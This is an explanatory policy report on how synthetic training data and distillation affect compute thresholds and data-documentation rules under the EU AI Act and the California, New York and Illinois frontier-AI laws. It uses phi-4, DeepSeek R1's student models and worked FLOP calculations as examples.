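# Synthetic data and AI oversight: do training-data rules and compute thresholds still work?

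## Synthetic data and the quantities regulators measure

Synthetic data is training data generated by an AI model or a simulation rather than collected from people or the world. Developers once trained large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, almost entirely on web pages, books and computer code written by people. They now mix in large amounts of text from other models, and in some stages of training a model learns mostly from its own output.

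The European Union and three US states use the amount of computation used to build a model to decide whether its developer has extra duties. The EU also requires developers to document their training data. Both measures are easiest to apply when a developer gathers human text and trains a model on it in one long run. Synthetic data makes them harder to apply because it changes that process.

### How developers train a language model

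A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, usually billions of numbers that the developer's software adjusts during training. The model handles text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more likely. After trillions of repetitions, the model can continue almost any text fluently, but it is still a poor assistant. The later stages, together called post-training, shape its abilities and behaviour. Developers show it good answers to imitate, train it to favour better answers over worse ones, and reward it for solving problems.

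All of this is arithmetic, and one arithmetic step (a single multiplication or addition) is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Processing one token takes about two FLOP per parameter, and working out the adjustments takes about four more. That gives a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Running a finished model, without adjusting it, costs only the first two.

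Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) says that phi-4, which Microsoft released in December 2024, has 14 billion parameters and was pretrained on about 10 trillion tokens. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token therefore gives roughly 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP for pretraining. The first step of post-training used about 8 billion tokens, less than a thousandth as many. For a model like this, pretraining accounts for nearly all the training compute. The first difficulty in measuring training compute is deciding which operations to count.

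### The main kinds of synthetic data

The most modest kind of synthetic data is a rewritten human text. The phi-4 team had models turn passages from the web into exercises, discussions and worked reasoning, partly to produce more text and partly to make it easier for a model to learn from. Abdin and colleagues give the example of a human solution to a mathematics problem that opens with the final answer. The person who wrote it could go back and edit, but a model that predicts one token at a time has to produce the answer before any of the reasoning. A rewritten solution puts the steps before the answer.

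A model can also write new material from a short prompt or a seed. The model that produces the material is the teacher, and the model that learns from it is the student. Training a student on a teacher's outputs is called distillation, whether those outputs are text or the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible token. The main teacher for phi-4 was OpenAI's GPT-4o. In a technique called "instruction reversal", the phi-4 team took existing computer code, had a model write a request for that code, and kept the pair only if code regenerated from the request was close to the original. For questions without reliable answers, the team generated several answers independently and treated the majority answer as correct.

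In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training data. It attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, called a rollout, and the software adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. The gains can be large. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the computation used to train AI models, cites R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its score on a 2024 American school mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much computation as pretraining.

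Much of this generated text never enters a dataset. To find the single tokens that determine whether a solution succeeds, the phi-4 team stopped an answer at successive points, had a model complete it many times from each point, and checked how often the completions were correct. Their published illustration uses 529 completions per token. For training, they kept a pair of single tokens, one that helped and one that hurt. Anyone who looked only at the stored data would badly underestimate the work behind it.

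Self-play resembles reinforcement learning on fixed tasks, except that the model's opponent or partner is a copy of itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way in 2017, from the rules alone, without human games. The difficulty rises as the model improves, because its opponent improves too. With language models, one copy can set problems for another to solve.

Finally, models can generate both tasks and the means of grading them. The standard example is Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025. According to Epoch AI, its developers used models to generate entire post-training environments, including tool specifications, tasks and marking schemes. The student model then produces rollouts inside these environments, so synthetic data is used to generate more synthetic data. Developers also train separate reward models solely to score the student's attempts.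 A one-page marking scheme may shape thousands of rollouts, so its contribution is hard to express in tokens or FLOP.

### How much of it developers use

Microsoft's phi series shows how fast the use of synthetic training data grew. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that the developers created roughly 20 billion tokens of new synthetic text for phi-1.5. Fifteen months later, Microsoft had created about 400 billion for phi-4, spread over 50 types of dataset.

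Abdin and colleagues also published the full data mixture for phi-4's pretraining. Synthetic text made up 40% of the training tokens, rewritten web pages 15%, and unaltered web text another 15%. The rest was code, some of it also synthetic, and acquired sources such as books and academic papers. Models therefore wrote at least 55% of the training tokens.

Epoch AI estimates that generating this material took about a quarter as much computation (which would be around 2 × 10^23 FLOP) as pretraining phi-4. The material's 400 billion tokens are only 4% of the 10 trillion used in pretraining, and generating a token takes a third as much computation per parameter as training on it. If the teacher had been the same size as the student, generation would have taken little more than 1% as much computation as pretraining. Most of the computation must therefore be due to the teacher being far larger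 than the student, probably more than ten times, though OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size.

Epoch AI calls phi-4 a relatively extreme example, so its ratio is a poor guide to other models. Even with generation included, phi-4's total is about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for its most capable category. Adding a quarter for generation would move a model over that threshold only if its other training used between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The total excludes the compute used to train GPT-4o, which is much larger and harder to assign to any one model trained on its output.

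phi-4, whose training data included synthetic text, beat its teacher, GPT-4o, by 56.1 to 50.6 on graduate-level science questions and by 80.4 to 74.6 on competition mathematics problems. On short factual questions, it scored only 3.0 to GPT-4o's 39.4. phi-4's developers also trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic data alone. That model did better than phi-4's predecessor on most tests but scored 14.8 points lower on a trivia test. When rewritten web pages made up half the mixture, the gap shrank to 7.7 points. At least at this size, models seem to learn reasoning well but facts badly from synthetic data. This gives developers a reason to keep collecting human text, to which data rules can still apply.

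Developers use synthetic data well beyond one model family. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 people who build generative AI and 10 specialists in responsible AI, at 14 organisations in the United States. They found that developers used models to produce data at nearly every stage of development, from pretraining to scoring finished systems. The developers had trouble defining what makes synthetic data good, and they mostly checked it by looking over a few samples. The sample of interviewees is small and the interviews took place in summer 2024, so they are better evidence of how widely developers had adopted synthetic data than of how much of it goes into a typical model.

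### What regulators measure, and why

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, measured in FLOP, above which a model or its developer has extra legal duties. Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind, which such rules would cover, note in a joint article that developers roughly allocate training compute before they begin, that auditors can check it afterwards, and that it allows comparison between companies. Training compute was also a fair guide to ability when the EU drafted its AI Act, because pretraining then accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute and more pretraining reliably produced a stronger model.

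The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has systemic risk if the "cumulative" amount of computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Providers of such models must test for serious dangers, reduce them and report incidents. When the European Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, the technology lobby group CCIA complained that they failed to raise an "outdated" threshold (Euronews, 2025). Lawmakers kept the threshold at 10^25 in the amended text (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

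The American states set the compute threshold ten times higher. California's law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York adopted the same definition in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and Illinois followed with an act that its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws will both start to apply on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

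The other measures concern data, and here the EU's rules are the fullest.

| What regulators measure | Rule as of December 2026 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, EU | More than 10^25 FLOP; in force | Pick out models with systemic risk |
| Training compute, California | More than 10^26 operations; in force | Pick out frontier models and their developers |
| Training compute, New York | More than 10^26 operations; from 1 January 2027 | Same as California |
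| Training compute, Illinois | More than 10^26 operations; from 1 January 2027 | Same as California |
| Dataset size, EU | No fixed line; one of seven criteria for designation | Catch capable models below the compute line |
| Sources of data, EU | Public summary of training content; fuller records for authorities on request | Show what went into a model |
| Particular data, EU | A policy for complying with copyright law, including owners' refusals | Protect the owners of the material |

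In the row on dataset size, "designation" means a regulator's decision to place a model in a regulated category even though it is below the compute threshold. The AI Act's criteria for designation include "the quality or size of the data set", with tokens as the suggested unit. Synthetic data makes this count ambiguous. Phi-4's mixture contained about 3.3 trillion distinct tokens, but the model trained on 10 trillion because the team repeated some sources many times. It used the synthetic text almost fourteen times and ordinary web text only about once. The two synthetic categories therefore make up about 18% of the distinct tokens but 55% of the tokens used in training. If a regulator asked for the size of the dataset or its synthetic share, a developer could truthfully give either figure.

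Synthetic data can weaken these tools in two ways. First, computation that would once have gone into a longer training run can go into generating text, tasks or grades instead, perhaps on another company's model, and whether it still counts toward the total depends on the wording of each law. Second, synthetic data can lose its provenance, the record of where data came from, which has to include which model generated the material and what that model was trained on. If GPT-4o turns a web page into an exercise, the exercise need not name the page, and it also draws on whatever GPT-4o learned from training data that OpenAI has not published. Kapania and colleagues, drawing on earlier critical studies, warn that this cuts the link between a system and the people whose data is in it, and makes it harder to hold anyone to account. Uncounted computation can be estimated, as with phi-4, but a missing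 source usually leaves nothing to base an estimate on.

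## How training compute is counted when a model writes the data

A developer can estimate training compute from the chips it used or from the size of the model. The hardware estimate multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × running time × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform each second if it never had to wait for data, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at close to 10^15 operations per second and typical utilisation in training at 20 to 60%. At 40% utilisation, two thousand H100s would perform about 1.8 × 10^24 operations in 26 days.

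The parameter estimate is the rule of thumb from the previous section. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND floating-point operations, and generating D tokens with it takes about 2ND. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) uses this estimate for distillation, adding the teacher's 2ND to the student's 6ND. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token. For these models, N is the number of active parameters.

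Both methods are approximate. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%. Across 23 models with enough published detail to apply both methods, the hardware and parameter estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A difference of that size is tolerable because the EU and American thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

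Synthetic data is harder to account for with the hardware method than with the parameter method. Chip records cover everything that ran on the developer's own machines, including data generation, but they cannot separate two jobs that shared a chip, and they leave out compute used by a teacher model in another company's data centre. The parameter method can count each stage separately if the developer knows the teacher's size and how many tokens it processed.

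### A worked example

Training a hypothetical student model with 30 billion (3 × 10^10) parameters on 10 trillion (10^13) tokens would take 6 × 3 × 10^10 × 10^13, or 1.8 × 10^24, FLOP. That is less than a fifth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Now suppose a teacher with a trillion (10^12) parameters wrote half of those tokens. Generating them takes 2 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^12 = 10^25 FLOP, which raises the total to 1.18 × 10^25 and puts the student over the EU threshold. Generation takes more than five times as much compute as training here because the teacher is 33 times the student's size.

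If the teacher's developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens, that training took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Adding this to the student's total gives about 1.32 × 10^26 FLOP, which also exceeds the American threshold of 10^26. The same student can therefore be below both thresholds, above one, or above both, depending on which compute is counted.

Developers also discard some of the text a teacher model writes. If the developer in this example discards three quarters of it, the teacher has to produce 20 trillion tokens to leave 5 trillion. Generation then takes 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the total, excluding the teacher's training, is 4.18 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer keeps only one token in ten, generation alone takes 10^26 FLOP. The student trains on 10 trillion tokens in every case.

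The teacher's design matters just as much. If the teacher is a mixture of experts that uses a tenth of its parameters on each token, generating 5 trillion tokens takes 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^25, and the total drops to 2.8 × 10^24, well under the EU threshold. A developer that rents its teacher from another company often cannot tell whether the teacher works this way.

In practice, too, generating data can take more compute than training on it. *Compress-Distill* (2026) used a teacher model to answer 345,383 questions, kept the 283,335 correct solutions, and used two other models to shorten them. This took about 424 H100-hours, compared with 281 to train all 55 student models in the project. These experiments were small, and chip-hours are only a rough guide to FLOP, so the ratio is not a reliable estimate for the largest models.

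Researchers disagree about what to include in total training compute. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation* (2026) counts the student's training, the teacher's scoring of the training text, and the student's generation of its own rollouts, including the prompts it processes. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared* (2026) reports only the student's training, leaving out the reinforcement learning that prepared the teacher. Either choice is reasonable in a research paper that states it openly, but under a legal threshold everyone must count the same way.

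### What the EU counts

According to Recital 111 of the AI Act, the "cumulative" compute counted toward the threshold covers activities meant to improve the model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Recitals precede the Act's articles and guide their interpretation without creating duties, but this one makes it hard to argue that synthetic data generation falls entirely outside the EU count.

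Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should generally count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the interpretation they set out.

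For synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, the developer counts the compute used to generate all of it, including any data it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. Under this rule, the hypothetical student model's total is 1.18 × 10^25 FLOP if its developer kept all the generated data and 4.18 × 10^25 FLOP if it discarded three quarters.

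The guidelines exempt synthetic data that anyone can access, because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. This makes sense for a developer that collects web pages and cannot know which of them a chatbot wrote. But the exemption applies no matter who published the data. If the student's developer posted its 5 trillion tokens online, its total would apparently fall to 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, though the guidelines don't specify whether the unpublished discards would still count. The main deterrent is that every competitor could then use the dataset.

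The Commission also excludes the compute used to train the parent model in distillation, to train auxiliary models such as reward models, and to run failed data-generation experiments that only taught the researchers something. But if a developer builds directly on another model's parameters, the compute used to train those parameters counts. A developer that starts from the trillion-parameter teacher therefore adds the teacher's 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to its total, whereas training a new model on the teacher's text adds only the compute used to generate that text.

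The guidelines contain no separate rule for a teacher model that belongs to another company. The duty to count non-public data still applies, so the developer has to estimate computation that it never saw. A draft from the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, had addressed this problem. The *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) recognised that a developer may not know how much compute a third party used for generation, or how many samples it rejected, and proposed to accept documented "reasonable estimates". The final text omits that passage. It instead lets a developer use any method that it judges accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports, and the developer must document its assumptions.

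A 30 per cent error margin is easy to meet for a training run on the developer's own chips, but very hard to meet for a rented teacher model, because the developer's estimate of its active parameters could plausibly be off by a factor of several. The margin also makes the notification threshold less exact. If the hypothetical student model's true total is 1.18 × 10^25 FLOP, an honest estimate of 9.1 × 10^24 is within the permitted error, and a developer with that estimate would have no reason to notify the Commission.

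The Commission defines training compute in two ways. To decide whether a model is general-purpose, for which the indicative threshold is 10^23 FLOP, it counts only computation that directly contributes to parameter updates. It uses the wider cumulative total to assess systemic risk. One model can therefore have two correct totals under the same guidelines, and a published figure is hard to interpret unless the developer states which definition it used.

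### American laws and the industry's method

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Epoch AI, the order counted compute used for pretraining and post-training, but not for generating synthetic data. This is an interpretation, because the order did not list what to count.

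California's SB 53 is more specific. It counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer makes to an earlier model. Rollouts fit under reinforcement learning, which cannot happen without them. The definition does not mention text that a separate teacher model generated beforehand. A regulator could argue that generating the data is part of the training run, but a developer could answer that the run begins when the data is ready. New York's definition is identical and has the same gap.

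For the hypothetical student model, the gap matters only if the developer discards a very large share of the generated text. If the developer discards three quarters of it, training and generation together still use less than half of 10^26 operations. Generation alone would push the total over the American threshold of 10^26 only if the developer discarded about nine tenths. Counting the teacher's own training would immediately put the total over the threshold, but California's definition does not clearly include that compute when the student starts from fresh parameters.

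The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, does not mention synthetic data. It recommends counting every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, and accepting approximations that change the total by less than 5%. It excludes operations repeated only to save memory. It also excludes discarded versions of a model, because their information does not go into the final one. A developer could use the same argument to exclude discarded text, but the Commission counts the compute used to generate that text, since the developer had to generate it to find the samples it kept.

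Epoch AI also excludes synthetic data generation from its estimates of training compute. Its definition is therefore narrower than the EU's, and a list of models above the EU threshold based on these estimates may omit some that are close to the threshold.

### The JRC study's argument for leaving generation out

Erben and colleagues wrote their study to help the Commission decide what "cumulative" should mean. The views in it are their own, and they disagree with the rule the Commission adopted for synthetic data. They propose three rules.

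Under the inclusion test, all computation that contributes directly to the final model's parameter updates is presumed to count. In doubtful cases, computation counts if it either updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that are specific to the model and depend on its current state. Generating text that a developer could just as well use to train another model does neither, so the compute used to generate it is not counted.

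Under another rule, developers report both a hardware and a parameter estimate and compare the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product) with the threshold. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the geometric mean is 1.18 times the lower one. The study's annex names the harmonic mean instead, which would give 1.17, so the inconsistency hardly matters when the estimates are this close. The main benefit of reporting both is that a large gap between them would alert a regulator to uncounted compute.

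The last rule sets a significance level, under which developers need not track in detail any operations that together use less than 20% of total training compute, unless the authority asks. Erben and colleagues chose 20% by rounding up the error that remains after averaging the two estimates. Generating phi-4's synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining the model, or 20% of the two combined.

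Erben and colleagues apply the framework to AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind built to learn Go through self-play. Searching through possible continuations to choose each training move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11 FLOP. Generating the data therefore used more than 99% of the compute. They count all of it because the positions depended on how well the program played at the time and would be much less useful to another model.

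Erben and colleagues' other case is Tülu 405B, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1 405B. In one stage of its post-training, several outside models and Tülu itself answered a set of prompts. Another model graded the answers, and the developers sorted them into pairs of a better and a worse answer. Before training on the pairs, the developers computed the probability that an earlier copy of Tülu assigned to each answer. Erben and colleagues exclude the compute used to produce the prompts, answers, grades and pairs, because that data can be reused. They count the compute used for the probabilities, which are useful only for training this one model, and for the training itself.

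The compute they include is about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, against roughly 4 × 10^25 for the original model. This is far below the 20% level, so Tülu's developers could ignore it. The model's average score still rose from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues present this as a limit of using compute to measure ability, which is why they would let the authority ask about small items.

The two cases also show a weakness in the inclusion test. Some of the answers in the Tülu dataset came from Tülu itself, but the test treats them as reusable and excludes them from the total because a fixed copy of the model wrote them before training began. It includes AlphaGo Zero's games because the program played them while it was learning. A developer could therefore do much the same work but remove a good part of it from the total by generating rollouts in large batches from a frozen copy, training on them, and repeating.

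Distillation from a teacher's probabilities poses a different counting problem. Erben and colleagues include it among the processes that count, on the grounds that a developer cannot easily reuse it elsewhere. But *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026), which measures the energy used in distillation, describes storing one set of teacher probabilities and sharing it among many students. Stored probabilities are about as reusable as stored text. The study itself lists distillation as an unsolved accounting problem.

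### Wider counts

Other writers would count more than the EU does. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper and colleagues (2025) set out seven principles, the first of which is to count all the cost and compute a project uses. Under that principle, the teacher's 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would count if the invented developer trained it as part of the same project. They also regard distillation as a loophole that accounting rules should close, exempt resources that are free and open to everyone, and suggest a spending threshold alongside the compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, also list the reuse of models, including distillation, as a way for developers to stay below a threshold.

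*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes the widest definition, which counts every computation that could have changed the result. If a model wrote some of the input, that model's training counts too, and so does the training of any model that wrote its data. The counting stops only where a person has changed the material significantly. The definition is consistent, but a developer would need records from its suppliers, and from their suppliers, to apply it.

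The table applies these approaches to the invented student. In the last column, the teacher writes four tokens for each one the developer keeps.

| Approach | Added to the student's own training | Total, all text kept (FLOP) | Total, three quarters discarded (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, if generation is outside the training run | Nothing | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Erben and colleagues | Nothing, because the text is reusable | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
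| European Commission, private data | Generation, including discards | 1.18 × 10^25 | 4.18 × 10^25 |
| Casper and colleagues, teacher in the same project | Generation and the teacher's training | 1.32 × 10^26 | 1.62 × 10^26 |

### Whether generation should count

The best reason to count the compute used to generate data is that it can replace training compute. A developer near a threshold could train a smaller student model for less time and use the compute saved to generate better text with a large teacher model. If only the student's training run counts, the developer reports less compute for a model that may be just as capable. The EU rule removes most of the incentive to do this when the data is private.

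Erben and colleagues reply that generating text is more like building a dataset than training a model. Nobody counts the effort that went into a human-written book, and a developer can store synthetic text for years and use it for several models. Counting generation could also produce odd totals. *Compress-Distill* used 424 hours of generation for 55 student models, which trained for an average of 5 hours each. Dividing the generation time equally would add under 8 hours to each student's total, while counting all of it for every student would add 424.

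Dividing the compute used to generate a dataset among the models trained on it makes sense if the aim is to measure resource use. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* does this for energy, dividing the teacher's nearly fixed energy use by the number of students, and finds that synthetic text needs somewhere between 6 and 23 student runs to break even on energy. Compute thresholds, however, are meant to identify models that may be dangerous. Later students learn as much from a dataset as the first did, and dividing the compute among them does not make them less capable. Reuse of a dataset is therefore a poor reason to leave the compute that generated it out of a model's total.

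The practical objections are stronger. Erben and colleagues point to UltraFeedback, a public collection of graded answers from 17 models, many of them closed systems whose developers had not disclosed how much compute they used. They also note that a developer might keep one answer in ten or one in a hundred, so identical training text can take very different amounts of compute to produce. Counting every discarded answer, as the Commission does, can multiply a model's total by ten without making the model nearly ten times better. The rule also penalises good record-keeping if a company that generates its own data has to count more compute than one that buys a finished dataset, because only the first has full records.

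How much these objections matter depends on who ran the teacher. A developer that generates text on its own chips knows the teacher's size and can log every token, including those it discards. Epoch AI reports that leading companies increasingly distil smaller models from their own larger ones, so many of the developers closest to the thresholds are in this position. They would only have to add generation to a calculation they already make. When the dataset is bought or the teacher is rented, the same rule produces a figure with little evidence to support it. The AI Office acknowledged this more openly in its draft, which provided for documented estimates, than in the final guidelines.

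The compute used to train the teacher is harder to count. In the invented example it makes up about nine tenths of the widest total, so leaving it out omits most of the computation behind the student. But Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to work out how much of a teacher's training passes into the data it writes, so a regulator has to count all of it or none. If the regulator counts all of it, a student that learned from a single page of the teacher's text would be assigned the same 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP for the teacher's training as one that learned from 5 trillion tokens.

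## Models trained on the output of stronger models

A student model can gain much of its teacher's ability with a small fraction of the compute used to train the teacher. An early example is DistilBERT, which Hugging Face distilled from Google's language model BERT in 2019. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of BERT's compute. If a regulator had counted only the compute used in each model's own training, BERT's total would have been about 33 times DistilBERT's, even though DistilBERT was nearly as capable.

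### How ability passes from teacher to student

In ordinary pretraining, the target at each step is the one token that came next in the text. If the sentence is "She poured the tea into the cup", the student's loss (its penalty) on the last word is −log q(cup), where q(cup) is the probability the student gave to "cup". For a given q(cup), the loss is the same whether the student put the rest of its probability on "mug" or on "Tuesday".

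A teacher's probabilities give the student a fuller target. Suppose the teacher gives "cup" 60%, "mug" 25% and "pot" 10%, and spreads the rest over thousands of other tokens. The loss is then

loss = −Σ p(v) log q(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. It is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. From this one sentence, the student learns that a mug was quite likely and Tuesday was not.

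If the student trains on the teacher's text instead, each target is again a single token, chosen by the teacher. Over many completions of the sentence, the teacher would write "mug" about a quarter of the time, so the student could learn much the same probabilities, but it would need many more examples. Developers partly make up for this by collecting text that contains more than the answer, such as the teacher's written reasoning. *AI insights model distillation*, a UK government guide, explains that students trained on this reasoning learn the teacher's way of working through a problem as well as its conclusions.

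For a regulator, the two methods differ mainly in who can use them. To get the full probabilities, a developer normally has to run the teacher itself, so it either owns the teacher or has downloaded its parameters, and it knows the teacher's size. But anyone who pays for a public service can collect the text it generates and resell it. A developer that buys this text may know only the name of the model that produced it.

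### What DeepSeek's students gained

The best-known case among reasoning models dates from January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, together with six smaller models trained on its output. DeepSeek's technical report says the company used R1 to put together about 800,000 samples, some 600,000 of them examples of step-by-step reasoning. It then trained existing open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families to imitate the samples. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning to train the smaller models.

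DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning without a teacher, so comparing the two versions shows what the teacher added. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B, taught by R1 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
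| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 7B, taught by R1 | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, taught by R1 | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter model learned far more from R1's text than from its own trial and error. The 7-billion-parameter student scored higher in mathematics than the 32-billion-parameter model trained by trial and error alone (55.5 to 47.0), but lower in science (49.1 to 55.0). Science questions depend more on stored knowledge, so this fits the finding on phi-4, where synthetic data produced strong reasoning but weak factual recall. The smallest student's results show that good training text does not make up for a lack of parameters.

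DeepSeek made these measurements itself, on problems much like those in the training samples. The mathematics competition has only 30 questions, so the seven-point gap between R1 and its best student model is about two questions. The gap between the two 32-billion-parameter models is too large to be explained by the small number of questions.

The computation involved was tiny. If the samples averaged 5,000 tokens, which is a rough guess because reasoning varies widely in length, the collection held 4 billion tokens.

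Training the 32-billion-parameter student for three passes over the samples DeepSeek generated with R1 would take about 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP. That is less than a thousandth of the roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP Alibaba needed to pretrain the underlying Qwen model on 18 trillion tokens. R1 uses 37 billion parameters on each token, so generating the samples took around 3 × 10^20 FLOP, or ten times that if DeepSeek kept only one sample in ten.

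### What the student's developer can report

The EU's rule on counting generated data therefore hardly matters in a case like this, where a developer fine-tunes an existing model on a few billion well-chosen tokens. Generating those tokens adds almost nothing to the total computation, and most of the computation behind the student's new ability went into training the teacher. The rule does matter when a large teacher generates trillions of tokens for pretraining, as in the worked example of the previous section.

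A company that distils its own model can report the teacher's compute as well as the student's, but one that buys text generated by someone else's model knows only the student's and cannot report the teacher's even if required to. Even the broad count in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* covers only what "the developer expends", which leaves out a teacher that someone else trained.

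The owner of the stronger model can log what it sends to each customer, but not what happens to the text afterwards. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that collecting outputs directly from a model may be simple enough to stop, while buying other people's conversations with it is much harder to detect.

### How the EU treats a distilled model

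The European Commission leaves the teacher's training compute out of a student's cumulative total, but some lawyers have read its guidelines the other way. The law firm DLA Piper advised in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) that the total for a distilled version must take into account the FLOP used to create the original.

The firm's reading is more accurate when a company distils its own model. The Commission regards anything a provider does downstream of a large pretraining run as further development of the same model, and it names distillation as one of the techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to draw. A small model distilled from a company's flagship could therefore have the same duties as the flagship, even if training the small model took little compute. But a distilled model can also have its own large pretraining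 run. Meta trained its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models with help from a larger model, Behemoth, and the guidelines do not make clear whether models like these count as new. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* raises the option of regulating developers or "model families" instead, which would make the question less important.

A different test applies when one company modifies another's model. As a rough guide, the Commission treats the second company as the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. DeepSeek's work on the Qwen model used less than a thousandth, on the estimate above, so DeepSeek would not count as the provider of the distilled model under this test.

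The Commission can depart from the one-third figure because the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. DLA Piper doubts that the figure is a good guide, because it has seen fine-tuning quickly make a material difference to a model's capabilities with far less than a third of the original compute. DeepSeek's results support that doubt.

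### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature tried to address distillation directly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally defined frontier models in two ways. The first definition covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second covered any model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

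This clause avoided the need to count the teacher's compute. A regulator would only have needed to show that the teacher was a frontier model and that the student's final training run met the $5 million cost threshold. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip running at 40% utilisation, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the clause could have covered models trained with nearly 30 times less compute than the main threshold.

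It would still have missed several kinds of student model. At the same prices, the hypothetical 30-billion-parameter student from the previous section would cost about $2.5 million to train, and DeepSeek's fine-tuning of the Qwen model only a few thousand dollars. The definition of distillation required a smaller student with "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the teacher's, so it excluded a student as large as its teacher. To apply it to a smaller student, a regulator would have had to test both models. The definition was also limited to supervised learning, which arguably excludes reinforcement learning in which the teacher only grades the student's attempts. And because the teacher itself had to meet the 10^26 definition, a model distilled from another distilled model was not covered.

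The larger gap was that the Act placed duties only on "large developers", those that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. A new company that distilled a leading model for $6 million would have made a frontier model under the Act but would have had no duties. In practice, the clause would mostly have stopped large developers from treating their own smaller models as exempt.

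The clause never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendment removed the distillation clause and the $100 million cost test, according to the law firm Cooley's comparison of the two versions, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), keeps only the 10^26 threshold, in line with California's law.

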